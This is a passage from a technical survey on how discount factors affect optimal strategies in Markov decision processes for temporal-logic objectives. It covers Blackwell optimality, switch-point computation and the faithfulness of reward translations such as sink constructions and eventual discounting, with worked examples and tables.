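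Discount factors attached to LTL operators come with no such guarantee. In a system where a fair coin decides at each step whether p holds, F G p has probability 0. If λ1 tends to one first, the expected score of F_λ1 G_λ2 p tends to 1 for every λ2, because the coin almost surely produces stretches of p of every length and a late start no longer lowers the score. If λ2 tends to one first, every finite stretch loses its value and the score tends to 0, matching the probability of F G p. Using this formula as a substitute for F G p therefore requires λ2 to be much closer to one than λ1.

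Such precautions do not work for G_λ p ∧ F_λ not-p, whose best score tends to 1/2 with a single factor. De Alfaro's link between the equations and the best achievable score holds for formulas with all their fixpoint operators at the front, so that one system of equations covers the whole objective. A conjunction of two separately discounted formulas does not have this form. Translating the undiscounted objective into a deterministic automaton and then discounting the automaton's states avoids the problem.

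## Finding the discount factors at which the optimal strategy changes

If the rewards in a product MDP do not depend on the discount factor γ, the optimal strategy changes at only finitely many values of γ, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute them all. Raising γ past one of these values can lower the probability that the optimal strategy satisfies the objective, even in a model with two strategies and three steps.

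### Why there are finitely many switch points

Take a memoryless strategy and let v(s) be its discounted value from state s. If r lists the expected reward in each state and P contains the transition probabilities under the strategy, then

v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r.

This is one linear equation per state. Cramer's rule gives each v(s) as a ratio of two determinants, each a polynomial in γ. The denominator, det(I − γP), is never zero for γ below one.

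The denominator comes from loops. Suppose a robot's goal is to open a jammed door that gives way with probability q at each attempt. The value v of trying until it opens satisfies v = γ(q + (1 − q)v), so v = qγ/(1 − (1 − q)γ). If a strategy never returns to a state before the run ends, its value is a polynomial in γ, such as 0.9γ for the fast route.

The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. Two memoryless strategies therefore have the same value either at every γ or at only finitely many. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that the numerator has degree at most 2n − 1 for a model with n states. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, show that a polynomial of degree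 n − 1 is enough if the strategies differ in only one state. In a ten-state model, the effect of changing a single decision can therefore switch between helpful and harmful at most nine times as γ varies.

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) studies undiscounted problems as the limit of discounted ones and shows that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal strategy. The proof takes four steps.

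1. At every γ below one, some memoryless deterministic strategy is optimal from all states at once.
2. There are finitely many such strategies, so there are finitely many pairs to compare. From each state, each pair either always ties or ties at finitely many discount factors.
3. Let γ̄ be the largest of these isolated ties below one. Above γ̄, no two strategies change order.
4. A strategy that is optimal at one discount factor above γ̄ is therefore optimal at all of them, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

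By the same argument, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many pieces, each with a fixed set of optimal strategies. *On the interplay between average and discount optimality in robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2025) credits this extension to Smallwood's *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966).

If the objective is F goal and arriving at step k is worth γ^k, a strategy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as γ tends to one. A Blackwell-optimal strategy therefore has the highest possible satisfaction probability. Among strategies that tie on this probability, it has the lowest average arrival time, because γ^k is about 1 − (1 − γ)k when γ is near one.

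Some switch points therefore don't change the satisfaction probability. Suppose one strategy reaches the goal at step 1 or step 4 with equal probability, and another always reaches it at step 2. The first is better below γ ≈ 0.618 and the second is better above it, but both always reach the goal. A user who doesn't care about speed can ignore this switch point, so noting the satisfaction probability of the best strategy on each interval helps.

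### How a higher discount factor can give a worse strategy

Suppose strategy X reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.2 and at step 3 with probability 0.6, and otherwise fails. Strategy Y reaches it at step 2 with probability 0.75 and otherwise fails. X is more reliable, with a satisfaction probability of 0.8 against 0.75. Their discounted values differ by

X − Y = 0.2γ + 0.6γ³ − 0.75γ² = γ(0.6γ² − 0.75γ + 0.2),

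which is zero at γ ≈ 0.386 and γ ≈ 0.864. X is optimal below the first point, Y between the two, and X again above the second.

| γ | Value of X | Value of Y | Satisfaction probability of the better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.480 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.704 | 0.677 | 0.80 |

Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the optimal strategy less reliable. The effective horizon at 0.8 is 5 steps, longer than any successful run in the example, so a horizon that covers the whole task does not prevent a less reliable strategy from being optimal. At 0.3, X is optimal only because of its small chance of immediate success. Its reliability hardly matters, since the later arrival adds just 0.016 to its value.

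The two reversals are already visible in how the strategies do against deadlines. X is ahead at a deadline of one step (0.2 against 0), Y at two steps (0.75 against 0.2), and X from three steps on (0.8 against 0.75). If D_k is the lead of X over Y in the probability of having reached the goal by step k, then

X − Y = (1 − γ)(D_1γ + D_2γ² + D_3γ³ + ...).

By Descartes' rule of signs, the two strategies tie at no more discount factors between 0 and 1 than the number of times D_k changes sign. A strategy that is ahead at every deadline is therefore ahead at every discount factor. In the two-route example, the lead changes once, at step 10, and there is one switch point. A user can estimate these leads by simulating both strategies and plotting the share of runs that have arrived by each step.

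The rule gives only an upper limit. If Y succeeded with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75, the lead would still change twice, but X would be better at every γ.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of discount factors chosen between 0 and 1, some MDP has two strategies that alternate as the unique optimum on the successive intervals. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the run. The other leads down a chain of states with rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on, so its value is a polynomial in γ. They use polynomial interpolation to choose rewards that make this value equal 1 at exactly the chosen discount factors.

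The chain needs both positive and negative rewards, but we can also choose where the reversals occur with reachability objectives. We start with a polynomial whose roots are the chosen discount factors and scale it down so that its coefficients can serve as probabilities. The positive coefficients can then be the arrival probabilities of one strategy, and the absolute values of the negative coefficients can be those of the other. For reversals at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this gives the following pair of strategies.

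| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy U | 0.016 | 0 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.410 | 1 |
| Strategy V | 0 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.984 |

U is optimal at discount factors below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 0.8, and V is optimal in the two intervals between these. At discount factors up to 0.8, the values of U and V never differ by more than 0.0005, so a learning algorithm working from samples would have trouble identifying the better one. The double reversal between X and Y is a more realistic concern, because their discounted values differ by up to about 0.02 in the interval where Y is better.

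### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

A Blackwell-optimal strategy is optimal from some discount factor onwards, but other strategies can still tie with it at isolated higher discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this with three actions, each of which starts a fixed sequence of rewards.

| Action | Discounted value | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
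| a3 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 |

The value of a2 equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2 and exceeds 1 in between. The value of a3 rises to 1 at γ = 3/4 and then falls. So a1 is optimal up to 1/4 and from 1/2 onwards, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. At 3/4, a3 is also optimal.

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal strategy is Blackwell-optimal. Here it is 3/4, although a1 stays optimal from 1/2 onwards. Solving the problem at a discount factor above 1/2 does not guarantee a Blackwell-optimal strategy, because a solver may return any strategy that is optimal at that discount factor. At 3/4 it may return a3, whose undiscounted total is lower by one ninth. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often treated the two thresholds as the same.

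The tie at γ = 3/4 also matters for nearby discount factors, because solvers usually stop at some error tolerance and the gap between a1 and a3, (16/9)(γ − 3/4)², is tiny near the tie. With a tolerance of 0.001, a solver could return a3 for any γ between about 0.726 and 0.774.

Reachability objectives also have such ties. Suppose one strategy reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.2 and at step 3 with probability 0.8, and another reaches it at step 2 with probability 0.8. The first strategy's value exceeds the second's by 0.2γ(1 − 2γ)², which is never negative and equals zero at γ = 1/2. The first strategy always succeeds and is optimal at every discount factor. The Blackwell threshold is still 1/2, because a solver may return the second strategy at the tie, and that strategy fails in one run out of five.

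All Blackwell-optimal strategies are optimal at exactly the same discount factors, so choosing a different one does not help. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that these strategies have the same values when the discount factor is near one. The values are ratios of polynomials in the discount factor, and two such ratios that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

### Testing changes in one state at a time

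Comparing all pairs of strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million memoryless deterministic strategies and about 550 billion pairs. But checking whether a given strategy is optimal only requires comparing it with the 20 strategies that differ from it in a single state.

Let v be the value of the current strategy. The gain from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current strategy is

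A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Lists of these gains are known as Veinott's comparison vectors. The strategy is optimal at γ exactly when none of its gains is positive. The reason is an identity for the difference between the current strategy and any other one, with value v′ and transition matrix P′:

v′ − v = A′ + γP′A′ + γ²P′²A′ + ...

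Here A′ lists, for each state, the gain from the action that the other strategy takes there. The matrices contain only probabilities, so if no gain is positive, the right-hand side cannot be positive either, however many states the strategies differ in. If some gain is positive, changing the action in that state alone improves the strategy. Two changes therefore cannot improve the strategy together unless at least one of them improves it alone.

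Allamigeon and colleagues prove this equivalence and use it to locate the Blackwell threshold. The threshold is a discount factor at which one of these one-state gains is zero, unless every optimal strategy is Blackwell-optimal at all discount factors. They minimise costs, which reverses the signs, and replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which makes their threshold a small number instead of one close to 1.

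Once a Blackwell-optimal strategy is known, the threshold is the largest γ below one at which any of that strategy's gains is zero, ignoring gains that are zero at every γ. At that γ, the changed strategy is also optimal but not Blackwell-optimal, so the threshold cannot be lower. In the three-action example, the gain from changing a1 to a2 last reaches zero at γ = 1/2, and the gain from changing a1 to a3 reaches zero at γ = 3/4, so the threshold is 3/4.

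### Mapping all the intervals

The one-state test also shows how far a strategy remains optimal, and this leads to a procedure for finding every switch point.

1. Solve the MDP at a starting discount factor where there are no accidental ties. (With a reward only on arrival, every strategy ties at γ = 0, so the start has to lie above it.)
2. Write the strategy's value as a function of γ and work out the gain from every one-state change. Multiply each gain by det(I − γP), which is positive below one. This leaves a polynomial with the same sign as the gain.
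3. Find the nearest root above the starting point. The strategy stays optimal up to that root.
4. Record the root as a switch point and solve again slightly above it. If the gains of the new strategy show that it is not optimal all the way back to the root, the step was too long and has skipped a switch point, so take a smaller one.
5. Repeat until no root remains below one. The last strategy is Blackwell-optimal and the last recorded point is the Blackwell threshold.

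Sometimes the old strategy is still optimal after step 4, because a gain has reached zero without becoming positive. The root still belongs on the map, since a solver could return a different strategy at that discount factor. Running the procedure downwards as well covers discount factors below the starting point.

Step 3 requires a reliable way to find roots. Sturm's theorem counts the distinct roots of a polynomial in an interval. It uses a sequence that begins with the polynomial and its derivative. Each later term is the remainder from dividing the second-to-last term by the last, with its sign reversed. The number of roots is the number of sign changes along the sequence when its terms are evaluated at the left end of the interval, minus the number at the right end.

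For the factor 0.6γ² − 0.75γ + 0.2 from the comparison of X and Y, the next terms of the sequence are 1.2γ − 0.75 and the constant 0.034. The signs are plus, minus, plus at γ = 0 and all plus at γ = 1. The number of sign changes falls from two to zero, so the factor has two roots between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving the interval then locates each root as precisely as the user wants. Because the theorem counts a double root once, it also detects gains that touch zero without changing sign.

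Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, find the intervals for a taxi driver who works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand. Cruising earns more immediately, by 5.25 in town 1, 1 in town 2 and 3 in town 3. Waiting makes it much more likely that the next trip ends in town 2, where fares are highest. At γ = 0 only the immediate fare counts, so cruising everywhere is optimal. The table gives the discount factor at which each switch from cruising to waiting would become worthwhile, given what the driver does in the other towns.

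| Current strategy | Change in town 1 | Change in town 2 | Change in town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise everywhere | never | **0.139** | 0.813 |
| Wait in town 2 only | 0.760 | already made | **0.524** |
| Wait in towns 2 and 3 | **0.789** | already made | already made |

The bold entries are the switch points, which Hordijk and colleagues give as 0.14, 0.52 and 0.79. Above 0.79, waiting everywhere is optimal, which makes it the Blackwell-optimal strategy. As the discount factor rises, the driver gives up the smallest immediate amount first and the largest last.

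The other entries show why the gains must be recomputed after every switch. For a driver who cruises everywhere, waiting in town 3 is better only at discount factors above 0.813. Once the driver waits in town 2, the value of being in town 2 rises, and waiting in town 3 becomes better above 0.524. The next switch has the opposite effect on town 1, raising its root from 0.760 to 0.789. Using only the roots computed for the first strategy would have put one switch point far too high and missed another.

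Solving on a grid of discount factors is simpler, but it can miss changes in the optimal strategy between grid points. In the example with X and Y, a solver finds that X is optimal at both 0.3 and 0.9, but those two results don't show that Y is better over almost half the range. The one-state test avoids this problem because the roots of the gains show exactly where X stops being optimal.

Smallwood's 1966 method works in much the same way. It finds the discount factor at which two strategies are equally good, and extends this to determine which strategy is optimal at each discount factor in a chosen range. Hordijk and colleagues report that it tests strategies that deviate in one action, but that it cannot identify a Blackwell-optimal strategy because its range has to end at a fixed point below one. Their method removes this limit by treating the problem as a linear program with the interest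 rate as a parameter. The entries of the simplex tableau, the table that the standard algorithm updates, become ratios of polynomials. The one-state gains appear in the tableau as "reduced costs" with the sign reversed, and each update changes the action in one state.

Exact mapping is practical only for small models. Updating the tableau takes on the order of A·N³ operations, where N is the number of states and A is the number of state-action pairs. For a car-replacement problem with 40 states, Hordijk and colleagues counted 32,000 tableau entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. A product MDP with 5,000 states and two actions in each would need about 10^15 operations for a single switch, and the polynomials' coefficients can become very long.

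### Finding the last strategy without the map

A user who only wants the Blackwell-optimal strategy can skip the intervals and compare values for γ just below one, without choosing a number. Substituting γ = 1 − δ in the comparison of X and Y, and dropping the common factor γ, gives 0.05 − 0.45δ + 0.6δ². For small δ, the sign depends only on the first nonzero coefficient. Here that is 0.05, the difference in satisfaction probability, so X is better when γ is near one. If the first coefficient were zero, the next one would determine the sign, which is how speed breaks ties.

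Hordijk and colleagues run the simplex method with this ordering in place of the usual comparison of numbers. The method reaches a Blackwell-optimal strategy after finitely many steps, and Sturm's theorem can then show how far the discount factor can fall below 1 before that strategy stops being optimal. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, apply the same kind of ordering to modern MDP algorithms. They give the first strongly polynomial algorithms for finding Blackwell-optimal strategies in deterministic MDPs, meaning that the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits its numbers have. For general MDPs, they give the first algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

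These methods need exact transition probabilities. If the probabilities are estimated, a first coefficient that should be zero will usually be slightly positive or negative, and the algorithm will then treat the estimation error as a real difference in reliability.

### Models that can keep switching

The finiteness argument requires a finite list of candidate strategies whose values are ratios of polynomials, and some extensions of MDPs do not provide both. In risk-sensitive control, where the score also depends on how much the total reward varies, an optimal discounted strategy may change its rule over time. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) describes a weaker counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for this setting. Under suitable mixing conditions, the strategy's rule for any given step, if used forever, is optimal for the long-run average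 once the discount factor is close enough to one.

In robust MDPs, the modeller knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each strategy by its worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct an example with a single decision between two actions whose worst-case values cross infinitely often as γ tends to one. Neither action stays optimal, so there is no Blackwell threshold and the mapping procedure would never finish.

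The example depends on an unusually shaped set of probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a threshold exists if the uncertainty is separate for each state and action and the sets of possible probabilities are convex, closed and describable with polynomials and exponentials. Their result covers the common ways of limiting how far the true probabilities may lie from an estimate, including a maximum error on each probability.

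## Choosing a reward translation that aims at the right strategy

A Blackwell-optimal strategy may or may not be the one most likely to satisfy the objective, depending on how the rewards encode it. The two coincide when the strategy earns a single reward on arrival at a goal. If it instead earns a reward at every visit to an accepting state, which seems the natural extension to "again and again" objectives, the optimal strategy near γ = 1 can fail in almost half of all runs even though another strategy never fails.

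### One reward on arrival

Suppose a strategy reaches the goal with probability p, and T is the step at which a run arrives. The run is worth γ^T, or 0 if it never arrives. Writing γ as 1 − δ gives

γ^T = (1 − δ)^T = 1 − δT + δ²T(T − 1)/2 − ...

If m is the average arrival time of the successful runs, the average over all runs is

E[γ^T] = p − (1 − γ)·p·m + terms of order (1 − γ)².

A Blackwell-optimal strategy puts reliability first and speed second because of the first two terms. If two strategies tie on both, the next term is larger for the one whose arrival time varies more, so arriving at step 1 or step 5 with equal probability is better than always arriving at step 3.

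The expansion also shows that, at γ = 0.99, making every successful run one step longer lowers the value about as much as reducing the success probability by one percentage point. Because (1 − δ)^T is never below 1 − δT, the value always lies between p − (1 − γ)pm and p. For the ten-step slow route at γ = 0.99, the bounds are 0.9 and 1, and the value is 0.904.

*ProCredit* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training models to act as agents, where each step is one turn of a task and the outcome is rewarded at the end. Each extra turn lowers the discounted reward by the same factor, whether or not the turn is useful. Models trained with γ = 0.95 took fewer turns than those trained with γ = 1 on easy, medium and hard tasks, and they lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

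A user with a finite-run objective can remove the preference for speed by always giving the reward at the same step. Suppose every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end if the automaton has accepted. Each strategy's return is then γ^H times its satisfaction probability, so the ranking is correct at every γ. If the episode instead stops as soon as the automaton accepts, the return is E[γ^T] again and speed matters. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses discounting for both kinds of episode.

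### A reward at every accepting state

An objective such as G F a has no moment of arrival. The obvious substitute is a reward of 1 at every accepting state, with the same discount factor at every step. The choice between actions A and B from Voloshin and colleagues shows what goes wrong. A is certain to visit an accepting state every second step, while B visits one at every step with probability α and otherwise never does. Their discounted returns are

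A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ... = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = α/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return when α(1 + γ) > 1, that is, when γ > (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.75, the switch occurs at γ = 1/3.

| γ | Return of A | Return of B | Satisfaction probability of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 7.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 75.00 | 0.75 |
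| 0.999 | 500.25 | 750.00 | 0.75 |

According to the caption of the paper's example, the agent chooses B "for any γ" when α is between one half and one. But by the paper's own equation for the two returns above, A is better when γ is below the switch point. This reverses the usual advice on choosing a discount factor, because here a low γ gives the right strategy, A, and a high γ gives the wrong one, B. Voloshin and colleagues call this failure "myopic", which is misleading because B is Blackwell-optimal.

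As γ approaches 1, the return multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the average reward per step. For A, this product is 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2, and for B it is α. In general, if a strategy satisfies the objective with probability p and its successful runs spend a fraction f of their time in accepting states, the limit is p·f. A strategy can therefore make up for a lower p with a higher f. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker example, in which one policy is certain to accept every ten steps, while another accepts at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never accepts. The limits are 0.1 and 0.5, so the reward favours the second policy by a factor of five. Maximising the average reward directly would make the same mistake, so translations to average reward, such as the one by Kazemi and colleagues, need a more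 careful construction.

The simple reward causes no problems when f is the same for every successful run. The usual automata for F goal, G safe and F G a have this property, because a successful run eventually stays in accepting states forever. Then f is 1, and the limit is the satisfaction probability. The simple reward causes problems for objectives that require the system to keep returning somewhere, such as a charger or a pair of rooms on a patrol.

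Some published guarantees for γ close to one ensure only that an optimal strategy has a positive probability of satisfying the formula. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, study objectives with several places to visit again and again. Their automaton records which places the robot has visited since it last completed the set, and gives a reward for each new one, with one common discount factor. They prove that if some memoryless strategy on the product satisfies the formula with probability greater than zero, then every optimal strategy also does so once γ is high enough. The proof compares a strategy that never succeeds, whose total reward stays bounded as γ tends to one, with a strategy that sometimes succeeds, whose reward grows without limit. It does not compare two strategies that both sometimes succeed,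 so in the choice between A and B, picking B with α = 0.51 would meet the guarantee. Oura and colleagues leave maximising the probability to future work.

Adding penalties does not fix the reward in general either. Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 method uses a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition consists of pairs of "bad" and "good" transitions. A run satisfies a pair if it makes the bad transitions only finitely often and some good one infinitely often, and it needs to satisfy only one pair. The method builds a separate reward function for each pair, which penalises bad transitions and rewards good ones. Hahn and colleagues show that this method can miss the optimal strategy. For example, suppose the robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability and can satisfy a different pair in each. The reward function for the first pair gives no reward in the second room, so a robot can maximise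 that function while doing nothing there, and fail the objective half the time.

### Ending the run at random

To aim at the right strategy, a translation needs scores that approach the satisfaction probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues explain why this is enough. A finite product MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, so there is a smallest gap d between two different satisfaction probabilities. Once every strategy's score is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, no strategy can outscore a more reliable one. The simple reward doesn't meet this condition, because A always succeeds but its rescaled score tends to 1/2.

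The construction by Hahn and colleagues passes it. It turns "visit an accepting state again and again" into "reach a goal", in four steps.

1. Add to the product MDP a new state t, the sink, where the run ends.
2. Choose a number ζ slightly below one.
3. At every accepting transition, send the run to t with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise let it continue as before.
4. Pay a reward of 1 on arrival at t and nothing anywhere else.

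A run that would make n accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ^n. If it would make infinitely many, it reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart they are. Without any further discounting, a strategy's score is therefore its satisfaction probability plus the probability that a run reaches the sink but would otherwise have failed. In the choice between A and B, the failing runs never reach an accepting state. A therefore scores 1 and B scores α at every ζ, so A scores higher whenever α is below 1.

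In other models, failing runs can collect a lot of credit. A robot that completes 1,000 rounds of its patrol and then always breaks down never satisfies the objective, but at ζ = 0.99 it scores 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996. The score follows the formula for G_λ safe from discounted LTL, with accepting visits in place of steps. As ζ tends to one, the credit for any fixed number of visits tends to zero. Hahn and colleagues prove that when ζ is close enough to one, every memoryless strategy that is optimal for reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability.

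They also prove that, for every ζ, a memoryless strategy reaches the sink with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies the objective with probability 1. So if a model has a strategy that never fails, an exact solver will find one even at a low ζ. An approximate solver may not, because the doomed patrol scores only 0.00004 less.

### Paying the reward earlier

A practical drawback of the sink is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99, a run makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) derive two versions that give reward sooner and rank the strategies the same way.

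The first keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching the sink is 1 − ζ times the average number of accepting transitions. The average total reward is the old score divided by 1 − ζ.

The other version removes the sink and discounts instead. The first accepting transition earns 1, the next ζ, the next ζ² and so on, regardless of how many steps lie between them. A run with n accepting transitions earns

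1 + ζ + ... + ζ^(n−1) = (1 − ζ^n)/(1 − ζ),

which is again the old score divided by 1 − ζ. The power ζ^i is the probability that a run in the sink model would have survived its first i accepting transitions.

The two versions have the same averages but very different spreads. At ζ = 0.99, a run that would visit accepting states forever earns 100 on average under both. With the sink, the number of transitions before the end is random, with a standard deviation of about 99.5, whereas the discounted run earns exactly 100 every time. A learner that works from samples therefore gets a much steadier signal from the discounted version, if its algorithm allows the discount factor to depend on the state.

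Eventual discounting, the remedy that Voloshin and colleagues propose, is the same idea. It gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and discounts by γ only there. A run with n accepting visits has a discounted return of (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1 − γ^n, exactly what the sink gives with ζ = γ. The two methods therefore have the same optimal strategies at the same setting, and a result about how close to one the parameter must be for one method also applies to the other. In both papers, this single parameter close to one determines how many accepting visits matter, not how many steps. A value of 0.99 gives substantial weight to about 100 accepting visits, which may take 100 steps or a million.

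Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge a remaining weakness. A strategy can visit accepting states very many times on runs that eventually fail, which makes it indistinguishable from a good strategy by either its return or its observed behaviour. A finite model has finitely many memoryless strategies, so the average number of visits on failing runs has a maximum. With continuous states or actions there may be no maximum, in which case no setting of the parameter comes with a guarantee.

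### Two linked discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues discount at every state, but use a different discount factor at accepting states. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B, while any other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. As γ tends to 1, γ_B must also tend to 1, but slowly enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0.

A run that visits an accepting state every m steps shows why the speeds must differ. Let v be its value at an accepting state. It receives 1 − γ_B at once. Before the next visit it passes through one discount of γ_B and m − 1 discounts of γ, and then it is worth v again:

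v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B·γ^(m−1)·v.

Solving for v gives

v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γ^(m−1)).

For m = 1 the value is 1. For larger m it is roughly 1/(1 + (m − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)), so the loss depends on the gap between visits multiplied by the ratio that Bozkurt and colleagues send to 0. At m = 100 and γ = 0.99999, the run is worth 0.91 with γ_B = 0.99 but only 0.01 with γ_B = γ. A discount factor of 0.99999 does not by itself protect a run that is certain to satisfy the objective from a score near zero. (For m = 2 the formula is the value of the alternating run in de Alfaro's equations, with γ_B as the factor inside the target set and γ as the factor outside.)

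The next table compares the translations on four strategies that all start in an accepting state. The patrol is certain to visit an accepting state every 100 steps forever. The doomed strategy stays in accepting states for 1,000 steps and then never reaches another. Scores for the simple reward and eventual discounting are multiplied by one minus their discount factor, so the highest possible score is 1.

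| Strategy | Satisfaction probability | Simple reward, γ = 0.99999 | Eventual discounting, γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (every second step) | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| B (every step, α = 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Patrol | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.092 |
| Doomed | 0 | 0.010 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 | 0.095 |

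With γ_B = 0.99, the doomed strategy has the highest score under the two-factor scheme, because 1,000 visits collect almost all the available reward. Raising γ_B to 0.9999 cuts its score to 0.095. But if γ stays at 0.99999, the patrol's score also collapses, to far below B's. Raising γ to 0.9999999 brings the patrol back to 0.91. Changing only one factor can therefore make the ranking worse. γ_B has to be close enough to one that visits in failing runs add little to the score, and γ has to be much closer still, so that the gaps between visits reduce it only slightly.

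Hahn and colleagues' 2020 paper clarifies the roles of the two factors. If a user gives the discounted version of the sink, with its parameter ζ, to an ordinary learning algorithm that also discounts every step by γ, accepting states get the factor ζγ and all others get γ. This is the two-factor scheme with γ_B = ζγ. The parameter ζ makes the reward faithful to the objective, while γ only helps the algorithm. This suggests choosing ζ first, based on the number of visits before a failure, and then raising γ. For a fixed ζ, the total reward is bounded, and Hahn and colleagues use a known theorem that every Blackwell-optimal strategy then maximises the undiscounted total.

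The expansion of E[γ^T] also applies here, with the sink as the goal. For the patrol at ζ = 0.99, the run reaches the sink after about 100 visits, 100 steps apart, or 10,000 steps. At γ = 0.99999 the speed term is 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1, so the patrol scores about 0.9. Applying γ on top of the sink therefore puts probability first and speed second, as with a plain goal, but speed now depends on the time to the sink, which grows with the gaps between visits and with 1/(1 − ζ).

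Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on two grid worlds where the robot sometimes slips sideways. In one, the robot had to settle in a safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned strategy took a detour that reached a safe cell with probability 1. In the other, a robot in a nursery had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, while following rules about when to alert an adult. The product MDP had 940 states, and the learned strategy followed the intended routes. Both results fit the theory, but the grid worlds are small and the gaps between visits are short compared with (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ) = 1,000 steps, so the experiments do not test the longer gaps for which the formula predicts problems.

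### How the translations compare in training

Hahn and colleagues compared the sink, the total-reward version, the discounted version and the simple reward on 11 examples with between 8 and 462 product states. They used Q-learning for all four, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action, and set γ to 0.99999 throughout. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, the episode length and ζ, they searched a grid of combinations, which took 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of computing time. A smaller check with lower discount factors gave very similar results.

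They selected settings in two stages. In the first, they used only information available to a user without a model, and kept the settings whose estimated value at the start was within 5% of the highest estimate. In the second, they used a model checker to compute the true satisfaction probability of each learned strategy, and kept the settings whose strategies came within 1% of the best possible probability. The table gives the training time in seconds of the fastest setting that passed both stages, for four of the examples. The last row counts the examples in which the fastest setting from the first stage failed the second.

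| Example | Sink | Total reward | Discount at accepting transitions | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskReward (8 states) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| grid5x5 (75 states) | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge (192 states) | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windyStoch (260 states) | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| Misleading first stage, out of 11 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The discounted version misled the first stage far less often than the sink did, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to its steadier returns. They judge the two about equal in training time. The total-reward version did badly, although it gives reward early. Its random returns worsened Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate, and some estimates were about 3.5 times too high. Since the first stage keeps the settings with the highest estimates, it favoured those with the most inflated estimates.

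The zero in the last column is easy to misread. The riskReward example offers a choice between a 0.9 chance of accepting at every step and the certainty of accepting at every other step. These are strategies B and A with α = 0.9, so the simple reward favours the risky strategy at any γ above 1/9. Yet Q-learning with the selected settings learned the safe one. Hahn and colleagues conclude that it had not converged to the strategy with the highest reward. The two errors cancelled out, and training that came closer to the reward's optimum would have lowered the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.9. Learning a good strategy with the simple reward is therefore no evidence that the reward is right, and longer training or a better algorithm may produce a worse strategy.

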